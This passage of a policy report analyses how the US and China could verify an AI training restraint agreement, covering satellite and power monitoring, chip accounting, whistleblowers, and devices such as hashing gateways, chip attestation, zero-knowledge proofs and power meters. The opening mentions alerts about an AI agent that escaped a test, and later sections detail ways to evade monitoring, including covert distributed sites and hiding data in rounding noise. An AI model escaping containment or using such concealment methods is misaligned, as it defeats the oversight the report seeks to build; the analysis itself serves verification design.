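An alert would also reveal something about the sender's technology. To explain how an agent escaped, a government might have to describe an unreleased model, the test it was in and the weakness it found. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. The transparency-security trade-off therefore arises on a small scale even without on-site inspection.

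The channel could provide a limited check on honesty. Victims sometimes detect an intrusion themselves, so China might learn of an American incident that Washington failed to report, or the reverse. A series of prompt and accurate alerts would give each side some reason to trust the other's reports. But the channel would not reveal training runs that cause no visible accident, and a restraint agreement would have to detect those runs.

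### Nvidia's chips as a test of American monitoring hardware

Beijing has already reacted to one proposal for monitoring built into chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include a way to confirm their location, so that smugglers taking restricted chips to China could be caught. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring such location checks, and Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market.

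On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited the American proposals for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that the chip had one, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against adding any remote off switch because hackers could use it too. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

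The regulator was objecting to both location checks, which report where a chip is, and remote off switches, which let someone else control it. Their risks are very different, but a buyer who can't examine everything inside a chip has to take the maker's word that it contains only a location check. China had some reason to worry. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers to see whether they ended up in China.

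Security may not have been Beijing's only or even main motive. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and accusations against Nvidia helped with that. In November 2026 Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips, which it can buy under licence, and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. The dispute was also about a device that one country would impose on the other to enforce export controls, whereas under a restraint agreement both sides would have the devices and could negotiate what they recorded.

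The case therefore shows that China will probably reject monitoring hardware that an American company designs and China can't examine. It is weaker evidence of how China would respond to a device that engineers from both countries build together. Washington would react much the same way to Chinese hardware, since it has restricted Huawei equipment in American telephone networks over fears of spying.

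American chip restrictions have added to Beijing's distrust. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department limited remote access to some advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

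### Would China exploit an agreement?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that Beijing supports AI arms control because it intends to cheat. According to the paper, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. The paper also argues that China gains if everyone else slows down, because it is behind in advanced models and the chips that run them. It compares such a treaty with the limits imposed on Germany after the First World War, which Germany broke while the other powers looked on, and with nuclear agreements that the Soviet Union violated.

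Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector who counted the equipment would find no difference. (They disclose that an AI model wrote most of this part of their article, and that its ideas and structure came from a conversation between one of them and the model.) Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

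An American company that secretly broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, leaks to the press and questions in Congress. A Chinese company acting on government orders would face much less of this. Identical inspections in both countries would therefore give Beijing more assurance than Washington, and the United States would need stronger monitoring in China to be equally confident. China would probably call this unfair, since it insists on "reciprocity" in its relations with the United States.

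The example of the brief and the email is less persuasive, because it is an argument against a rule on what people may do with a model, but not against a cap on the size of training runs. Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing time can't be inspected or limited either, but they don't discuss the methods researchers have proposed for measuring it.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China chips, also depends on monitoring, because Washington must know where chips go. They list the gaps themselves. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If the United States could close these gaps, it would also have much of the information needed to look for covert data centres. If it can't, China will be able to evade export controls as well as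 treaties.

Dodge and Hochberg infer that China plans to cheat on an AI agreement from its conduct in trade and from the behaviour of other authoritarian states. They cite no Chinese document that reveals such a plan. Accusations that Chinese companies copy American models make the inference more plausible to many people in Washington. Even if it is correct, an agreement could still be possible, because in Coe and Vaynman's model a state that would cheat whenever it could get away with it still keeps a deal if it expects to be caught. Dodge and Hochberg's stronger claim is that democracies fail to act even after they catch a violation, as with interwar Germany, which is a problem better monitoring can't solve.

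### How much room do other specialists see?

People who favour talks with China mostly have modest hopes for them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives Beijing a reason to avoid a freeze and Washington a reason to keep advancing. He still considers dialogue useful for building confidence.

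Others would begin with subjects that expose very little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could become a foundation for later ones.

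The nuclear record partly supports these specialists, since the superpowers opened a hotline in 1963 and didn't accept resident inspectors until 1987. But the hotline didn't cause the inspections, and 24 years is a very long time in AI. None of these specialists claims that either government is ready to admit inspectors. They disagree with Dodge and Hochberg mainly about whether small steps are worth taking before anyone knows if larger ones will follow.

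Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. Trump and Xi relied heavily on their personal relationship at the meeting, but an inspection system would have to keep working after Trump leaves office in two years.

Public opinion could also restrict what either government can sign. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. This suggests that many Americans would accept a limit, but the survey did not cover whether they would let Chinese officials into American data centres to check that the United States was complying.

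## How much could be checked without entering a site?

Governments can watch each other's data centres without asking permission, and private researchers already do. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues think such methods can reveal the broad outline of a rival's investment in compute and power. But they think these methods are of limited use for checking rules about computation, because a state can't reliably learn from outside what another's chips are doing in detail.

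### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Its model uses the number and width of the fans and the size of each cooling unit. TechSpot reports that the estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

Outsiders can estimate the capacity of a very large site without being sure who uses it. *Google Omaha*, an entry in Epoch AI's public directory, combines satellite images with regulatory filings and data on chip supply. It estimates that the Nebraska site has 237 megawatts of power for computing, holds the equivalent of about 199,000 H100s and cost $9 billion. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

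Smaller sites are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site, which holds about 10,000 H100s, stands out because it needs the cooling plant of a much larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

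Infrared cameras could help identify a large computing site even if the building looks ordinary. Wasil and colleagues consider them promising because the site's heat is difficult to mask. But factories also give off heat, and a determined state could put a site underground or release the heat less conspicuously. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling machinery may detect an underground site, but only if someone places them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than search a country.

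### Electricity records and intercepted signals

A data centre draws power steadily, whereas most shops and offices use much less at night. An analyst with electricity records could therefore spot a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above. Wasil and colleagues suggest roughly estimating the number of computing operations from its energy use.

Many other customers draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many Chinese ones. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar demand. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the American government has identified 137 in the United States. A 10-megawatt load is therefore a reason to look more closely at a site, but weak evidence that AI is being trained there.

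Foreign governments also can't normally read these records unless the utility cooperates or a spy obtains them. A site with its own generators may not appear in them. Scher and Thiergart put the power demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, somewhat above the rounded 100 megawatts in the running example. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much.

Signals intelligence reveals little about the computation. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, but this traffic stays inside the site. Much less data crosses the site's outer connections, and an operator can cut those connections. Spies may learn more by intercepting what people write about a project or by breaking into its computers. But a government that learns of a violation this way may struggle to convince others, because it will want to protect its source. Baker and colleagues note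 that third parties find national intelligence harder to verify.

### Counting chips and following payments

Chip accounting can put an upper limit on how many chips a state could be hiding, even if the verifier doesn't know where to look. The verifier adds up the chips that factories have produced and subtracts those it can locate. The remainder is the most that could be in covert sites.

Public accounts of who owns advanced AI chips are still too rough to rule out a large hidden training run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If each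 were as fast as an H100 and all worked together, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three days.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI estimated that by 3 December 2026 its directory of sites covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The directory concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so most of the missing capacity may be in places Epoch hasn't studied.

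Governments could learn more from manufacturers' sales records and customs data. The United States' Blue Lantern programme already checks some arms exports before a licence is granted and after delivery, and Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI chips. But customs data wouldn't show chips that a country makes for itself. To count Huawei's chips, for example, the United States would need records from Chinese factories, which the Chinese government would have to agree to provide.

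Payments may also reveal large sites. At the cost per chip implied by Epoch AI's Omaha estimate, a 100,000-chip site would cost about $4.5 billion and a 10,000-chip site about $450 million. Banks could report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. This would work better against smugglers and private companies than against a government, which could pay through its own agencies and tell its banks not to report the purchases.

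Published documents sometimes reveal what chips are for. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips and AI models trained on them. But a military can stop publishing such documents once it knows that rivals are reading them.

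### Whistleblowers

Someone who works on a secret training run can tell a verifier what the chips are computing, which satellite images and sales records can't show. Verifiers could also use whistleblowers now, without any new technology. Scher proposes anonymous reporting channels, cash rewards and asylum for the whistleblower's family. His model is an American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

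Large projects are more exposed to whistleblowers because more people know about them. If each person who knows about a covert site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 63 per cent with 100 such people and 18 per cent with 20. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear for this reason.

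*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical spying easier but also spreads false information. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate. Informants may also be mistaken or lying, so a verifier would want to check their reports against satellite images or chip records before accusing anyone.

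### What the evidence would show at two sites

The table applies these methods to two sites from the running example, assuming that nobody is trying to hide them.

| Evidence | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | a large plant, visible during construction and afterwards | unusually large cooling equipment for a small building |
| Electricity | 100 to 130 megawatts | about 10 megawatts, similar to many other customers |
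| Share of the world's 20.2 million chips | 0.5 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| Approximate cost | $4.5 billion | $450 million |
| Time to complete a threshold run | 29 days | 290 days |

At the larger site, an analyst could follow the construction, estimate the number of chips and perhaps see from power use that they were busy all month. This would show that the site could have completed a threshold run. Such evidence wouldn't show, at either site, whether the chips had trained a model or answered customers' questions. If a state has declared the site, the verifier needs information from inside it to find out which.

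An agreement could require states to declare every data centre above a certain size. An undeclared site would then be a violation whatever its chips were doing. Other states could check this rule from outside much more easily than a rule about training runs.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners weren't hiding them. If owners did hide their sites, nobody could rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal. The figure of 10,000 is based only on Clymer's test. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain.

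These estimates don't cover how long it would take to find a site. Suppose analysts have a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular site each month. They would probably miss it during a 29-day training run, but if the site took 18 months to build, they would have an 85 per cent chance of finding it before training began. A smaller site could fit inside an existing building, leaving no construction to watch, and the monthly chance might be only 3 per cent. Its training run would take 290 days, so analysts would have about a 25 per cent chance of finding it before the run ended. Early warning depends heavily on noticing construction or missing chips, because a large site can finish its run soon after it opens.

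### How much could a state hide in total?

A state could spread its covert chips across many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to distribute training this way with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If they are right, a state could divide 100,000 chips among 100 buildings, each too small for satellites to identify reliably. The verifier would then depend mainly on chip accounts and informants.

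*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the Plan A scenario, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips in such a search. It adds that a state using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

In an analysis quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates how much of the world's AI compute China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It puts an 80 per cent probability on a share between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent. This assumes that China runs a competent effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. The group remains very uncertain about covert projects, and its members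 had different intuitions about them.

Even a small percentage comes to 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the median estimate, because the scenario assumes many more chips than exist today. At the speed in the running example, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two days. No one could therefore guarantee that a limit on large runs was being followed, even if the hidden project fell far behind the monitored ones. The forecast of more than a decade also depends on how much the covert project learns from everyone else. Plan A limits progress in algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, can spread to covert projects.

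Sites will also get harder to detect as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart report that computing per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues for five years, a site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s will need only about 10 megawatts, the power level at which satellite detection begins to fail.

### Research that needs only eight chips

Outside monitoring would be least effective at checking restrictions on research, since about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Barnett (2025) reached that figure in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by identifying 36 techniques and using the papers that introduced them to estimate how much computing the experiments had used. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose inventors used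 a machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Even eight H100s draw only about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later testing that showed which ideas worked in larger models, and secret techniques from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A real research programme would probably need more chips than the published experiments did. But researchers under a limit would also try to use fewer, so the figures could be too low or too high.

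Barnett finds that the hardware used in experiments to develop new techniques has roughly doubled in capacity each year, and projects that a typical innovation in 2028 would require about 1,000 H100s. Even that many would draw only about one megawatt, and satellites reliably detect only much larger sites. To enforce a ban on research, outsiders would have to rely mostly on people, including informants and researchers who publish their results despite the ban. Scher suggests collecting scientific papers systematically, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear research, but this wouldn't catch a government team that published nothing.

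### Why watching from outside still needs consent

Outside monitoring is the easiest kind for a government to accept because no foreigner enters its buildings or attaches a device to its machines. It also reveals little that rivals couldn't already see, and refusing permission wouldn't stop their satellites.

It can still make their work much harder, for example by interfering with satellites or covering cooling equipment. The bans on interference and deliberate concealment in SALT I and later treaties addressed this problem, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar commitments for AI, along with exchanges of data. A rule for data centres could include these promises:

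- Neither state interferes with satellites that the other uses to watch data centres.
- Neither deliberately hides the cooling or power equipment of any site above an agreed size, such as 10 megawatts.
- Each announces the location and planned power supply of such a site before construction begins.
- Each keeps electricity records for these sites, as well as records of chip production and sales, and shares agreed totals.
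- Neither punishes people who report a suspected violation through an agreed channel.

The last two promises go well beyond what SALT I required of the countries being watched by satellite. Sharing chip totals would reveal figures that Beijing may want to keep secret, and both governments would be reluctant to let employees report to a foreign body. An agreement could begin with the first three promises.

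Even a ban on concealment could conflict with legitimate security needs. A government that expects an attack on its data centres has good reason to build them underground, and its rival couldn't easily tell whether it was protecting a site or hiding one. The agreement could allow underground sites as long as the state announced them and left their cooling and power equipment visible. The state would have to accept that this equipment would also show an attacker where to aim.

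## Could devices prove compliance without revealing secrets?

The ideal monitoring device at a declared site would reveal only one fact, such as whether any undeclared training run took place. Nuclear inspectors have used instruments that came close to this.

### From neutron counts to information barriers

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used neutron measurements to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s without opening the sealed canister. This worked because the SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that these measurements were the treaty's only check on nuclear components themselves. They revealed little about how the warheads worked.

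START turned a similar measurement into something close to a pass-or-fail test. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out the steps for air-launched cruise missiles. The host's escort first measured the background radiation twice and averaged the counts. The limit was this average plus four times its square root, so an average of 100 gave a limit of 140. The escort then took readings at up to four points that the inspectors had chosen on the missile or its container. If no reading exceeded the limit, the inspectors had no right to look further. A non-nuclear object would exceed such a limit by chance only a few times in 100,000. According to Sandia National Laboratories, inspectors later used newer neutron detectors in Russia under New START to confirm declarations that objects were non-nuclear.

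A detailed gamma-ray reading can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but it also contains clues to the warhead's design. *Arms control treaty verification*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, describes the same problem for neutron images, which have to show enough for verification without being overly intrusive. Engineers designed information barriers to solve this problem. These are sealed units that take the detailed measurement, compare it with agreed values and show only a green or a red light. No arms control treaty has yet relied on them to inspect warheads.

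Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification works because experts can independently check physical measurements, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. A cap on training would be easier to verify because computation uses chips, time and electricity, though none of these is as clear a signal as a neutron count. The table compares the four main designs researchers have proposed.

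| Design | What it can show | What it could reveal | Main cost | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic and re-run samples | declared work matches the data that entered and left the site | how busy the site is; everything, if the re-run facility leaks | stored data and a secure cluster for re-runs | a detailed design, not yet built |
| Signed reports from chips | which software ran, and perhaps how many operations it used | whatever the report lists; more if the chip's security fails | new chips, and years to replace old ones | on sale for cloud security, not ready to resist a government |
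| Zero-knowledge proofs | a declared computation took place as described | almost nothing else | about 1,000 times the original computation for fine-tuning | demonstrated on models far smaller than the largest |
| Power meters | a rough limit on total computation | when and how hard the chips work | sensors, plus a trusted cluster to narrow the estimate | usable for rough readings, too imprecise alone |

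*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature.

### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Verification would then take four steps:

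1. The gateway calculates a hash of the data that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from it, and changing the data would change the hash.
2. The verifier receives the hashes and records when each one arrived. The site's owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility re-runs the work, and reports whether the results match and whether the work complied with the agreement.

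The hashes fix what crossed the site's boundary, so the owner can't substitute a false, innocent record afterwards. The owner could still train a model secretly inside the site. The gateway is meant to stop the owner from getting the results out, since a model is of little use if it can't leave the site or answer queries.

The number of random samples a verifier needs depends on the share of logged work that breaks the rule, not on the size of the log. If that share is p, the chance that k samples include at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 1 per cent of the work is forbidden, 300 samples give about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If 0.1 per cent is forbidden, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

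One threshold run uses about 8 per cent of a year's chip time at the 100,000-chip site in the running example. If the verifier samples in proportion to chip time, 37 samples give the same 95 per cent chance of detecting it. If ten such sites shared the run, 300 samples from their combined logs would probably still detect it.

These figures hold only if the log is complete and every sample that contains a breach reveals it. If re-running forbidden work exposes it only half the time, the number of samples needed rises from 300 to 600. If the work never enters the log, no number of samples will find it. A slice of a forbidden run may look identical to a slice of a permitted one, because only the total length differs. So the log would have to show which earlier version of a model each piece of work started from.

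Re-running has a technical weakness too. Chips may round numbers in a different order each time, so the same job can give slightly different results. If the verifier tolerates these differences, the owner can choose between almost equally likely answers and use the choices to encode a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with every chip serving customers at full speed, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes results repeat exactly, supposedly with little loss of speed. If it works as claimed, the verifier could insist on an exact match and prevent most of this leakage.

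The hashes reveal nothing about the data's content, though their number and timing may show how busy the site is. The re-run facility poses a greater danger to the owner because it has to hold the model. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Storing the data would add little to a data centre's costs.

### Signed reports from chips

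Some AI chips already contain a secure area, which protects code and data even from the owner of the machine. Ansari describes the one in Nvidia's H100. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature. It can then sign a report on the software it is running, and an outsider can check the signature without seeing the model or its data. Under a restraint agreement, such a report might give only the number of operations in a training run.

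Companies built this technology to protect cloud customers, and a government that owns the chips and can open them is a much stronger opponent. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly broke Intel's older secure areas. The H100 also has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. The protection on chips of that generation didn't cover several chips working together, and a large training run needs thousands. Nvidia had said it would add multi-chip protection in a later generation.

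A chip designed for verification could do better. One proposal spreads 10,000 small metering circuits across the chip, which would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another puts a separate processor next to the AI chip to monitor its instructions and data, inside an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone opens it. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide adoption another four years. If work began at the end of 2026, such chips would become common between 2032 and 2034, and the millions of chips sold before then would lack this hardware.

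Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA works to this standard at nuclear sites. It is easier to meet than tamper-proofing, but someone has to examine the chips regularly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for AI. The owner first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights and data. The owner then rewrites the computation as a very long list of equations and shows that the secret values satisfy all of them.

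The verifier can use a method called sumcheck instead of checking the equations one by one. Much of a model's computation consists of long sums, and sumcheck reduces checking a sum of about a million terms to 20 rounds of questions. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the owner must reply with a short formula that fits its earlier answers. An owner who claimed a false total would almost certainly contradict itself.

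These proofs rely on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip's maker. Anyone can check one within seconds, but producing one is slow. Proving that a model with 13 billion weights processed a single text of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) takes close to 15 minutes on one data-centre chip. Proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model, takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

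If that ratio also applied to full training, the 29-day run in the running example would need another 79 years on its 100,000 chips to generate the proofs. Proving one randomly chosen step in a thousand would roughly double the computation, which a government might accept for a few large runs. The extra computation needed for proofs may also fall. One company says it can prove the answers of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens per second, but Xia and colleagues note that the claim comes from a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

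Even if proofs took less computing power, they would cover only the computation that the owner declares. They can't show that the same chips did nothing else last month, so the verifier also needs a way to limit the chips' total computation.

### What a power meter can exclude

Every operation uses electricity, so a meter that the owner can't alter might provide that limit. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested the idea on Nvidia's A100 chip. They assumed a perfect meter and an owner who did the declared work but might also have done other work.

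Their result takes the form of a number, β, the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't exclude, as a share of what the chip could do in the declared number format. It depends on h, the share of that capacity that the declared work uses. With their measurements, β is approximately the smaller of these two values:

0.26 + 2.14h and 2(1 − h)

The first value is the energy limit. An operation in the declared 16-bit format uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers involved. The verifier has to allow for the highest figure. If the real work used only the lowest, the remaining 1.09 picojoules per operation could have powered hidden operations that use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Dividing 1.09 by 0.51 gives the 2.14 hidden operations per declared operation. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when idle.

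The second value is the time limit. Declared work leaves 1 − h of the chip's time free, and hidden work in a simpler 8-bit format can run twice as fast. The two limits are equal when h is 0.42, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16. So in the worst case, a meter can't rule out hidden work that exceeds the chip's whole declared capacity.

That worst case may be impossible to reach with any real schedule. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues compared an honest run with one that used the same energy but hid extra work equal to 0.41 of capacity. The true maximum for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity. A secret training run would probably need 16-bit arithmetic, which lowers the upper figure to 0.66.

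A verifier could narrow the range by re-running the declared work on its own chips to measure how much energy that work should have used. This lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the verifier knows how fast the owner's chips ran, because speed affects the energy per operation. Otherwise the figure stays near 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for determining that speed. If the hidden work also resembles one of two AI workloads they tested, the figure falls to 0.071, or to 0.059 with a tighter estimate of idle power.

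Kimpson and colleagues don't extend these results from one chip to a whole facility, where cooling and power conversion would add uncertainty. If the figures carried over to the 100,000-chip site, a bound of 0.66 would allow about eight hidden threshold runs a year, and a bound of 0.059 would allow three-quarters of one. Power readings at that level of precision could support other evidence, but if meters were the only check, a state with several sites could still hide a run.

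A verifier might learn more from the meter by studying how power use changes over time as well as the total. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from records of power, network and chip use. The users whose records it analysed weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against users who were.

An antenna beside the racks might provide the chip speed needed to make power measurements useful. But Kimpson and colleagues also cite research in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A sensor good enough for this purpose might therefore need its own information barrier.

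### Who builds the device?

Each side would suspect a device built by the other. The owner would worry about spying, as Beijing did with Nvidia's H20 chips, and the verifier would worry about false reports. Examining the finished device may not resolve these suspicions, since a chip like Nvidia's H100 contains 80 billion transistors. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that no single technique could rule out tampering by a highly capable opponent.

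The negotiators of START solved this problem for neutron detectors by letting each side check the equipment after the other had handled it. The inspecting side supplied the equipment, but the host could first buy or examine one of each item and had 30 days to approve or reject it. When the sets for use in inspections arrived, the host could partly dismantle them while the inspectors watched. The sets then stayed in the host country in the inspectors' tamper-proof containers. At each inspection, the inspectors chose one set and tested it with a known radiation source.

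Random selection can extend this approach to large batches. If one device in ten contains a hidden function, dismantling 29 devices chosen at random gives examiners a 95 per cent chance of finding it, provided they recognise it. The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar deterrent at Votkinsk, where American inspectors could open eight randomly chosen missile canisters a year.

Dismantling a random sample of the monitoring devices protects the verifier better than the owner. To hide a large training run, an owner would have to tamper with many of the devices that monitor its chips, and a random check would probably find one. A verifier who wanted to steal a model might need only one device rigged to leak it. If one device in 100 is rigged, dismantling half of them leaves a 50% chance of missing it.

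The two countries could also design and manufacture the device together from published plans. They would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched those plans, a problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. The more skilled team might hide something the other missed. Both governments would also have to watch every stage of production, possibly in a third country's factory.

Simple, older components give a dishonest manufacturer fewer places to hide anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* describes most INF inspection equipment as deliberately "low" technology. For START, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the body that settled the treaty's practical details, specified an exact design with two neutron detectors, their amplifiers and cables, and a counting time of 150 seconds. A power meter could be almost as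 simple, but a gateway couldn't, because a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion bits per second.

A simple component could still limit the gateway's output to, say, 1,000 bits per second, regardless of what the complicated electronics behind it do. At that rate, one terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 250 years to leak. A page describing a training method, with perhaps 3,000 characters or 24,000 bits, would take 24 seconds. This limit would therefore protect weights very well, but protecting methods would require a far lower one. If the device sent one yes-or-no answer a day, leaking the page would take about 66 years, provided the timing of the answers carried no extra information.

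The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The verifier's own processor calculates the hashes, which leave through a single optical fibre. A splitter, which has no electronics, sends the owner a copy of the light. The owner has the original data, so it can recalculate each hash and confirm that nothing else went out. The owner also controls a device that releases the hashes on a fixed schedule, so that the verifier's processor can't send information through their timing. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't changed the hashes.

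Either side could hide messages in some technical details of the traffic, so the gateway also has to replace those details with random numbers. Each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them into a result that neither side can choose.

This is the most promising answer so far, because each government needs to trust only its own electronics and some simple optical parts. But engineers haven't yet built the hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, which is far too slow for one cable. Cankaya and colleagues point out, however, that existing equipment does similar work at full speed.

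The design also doesn't show how both sides could trust the facility where work is re-run. Ansari describes an earlier proposal for a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that monitored cables could make it safe to re-run work on chips the verifier doesn't trust, but this too is untested.

The gateway works only if all data leaving the site passes through it. One unrecorded cable or hidden radio link would defeat it, and the gateway could not detect either. Cankaya and colleagues leave finding such links to physical monitoring of the site, so people would still have to go in to check the walls, cables and seals.

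## What kind of human access might governments accept?

Besides installing the devices and checking them for tampering, people have to resolve anomalies. If a site's chips drew full power for a month but logged little work, the cause could be a broken sensor or a secret training run. Devices can't help at a covert site, because its owner never agreed to install them. If missing chips and satellite images point to a particular building, someone may have to look inside.

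Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections could begin at once, since inspectors need no new technology to count chips and install cameras that show whether any leave the building. Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors at first because chips that can securely report their own use are still years away, but they think existing chips could get the new features within one or two years once the technology is ready. Under their draft, chips that the verifier can't monitor well enough must stay off, which gives the owner a strong reason to let inspectors in.

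### Who inspects?

A rival's inspectors have the strongest motive to search thoroughly, and their own government will believe what they report. But they are the people the host most wants to keep out, because some of them will probably work for an intelligence service.

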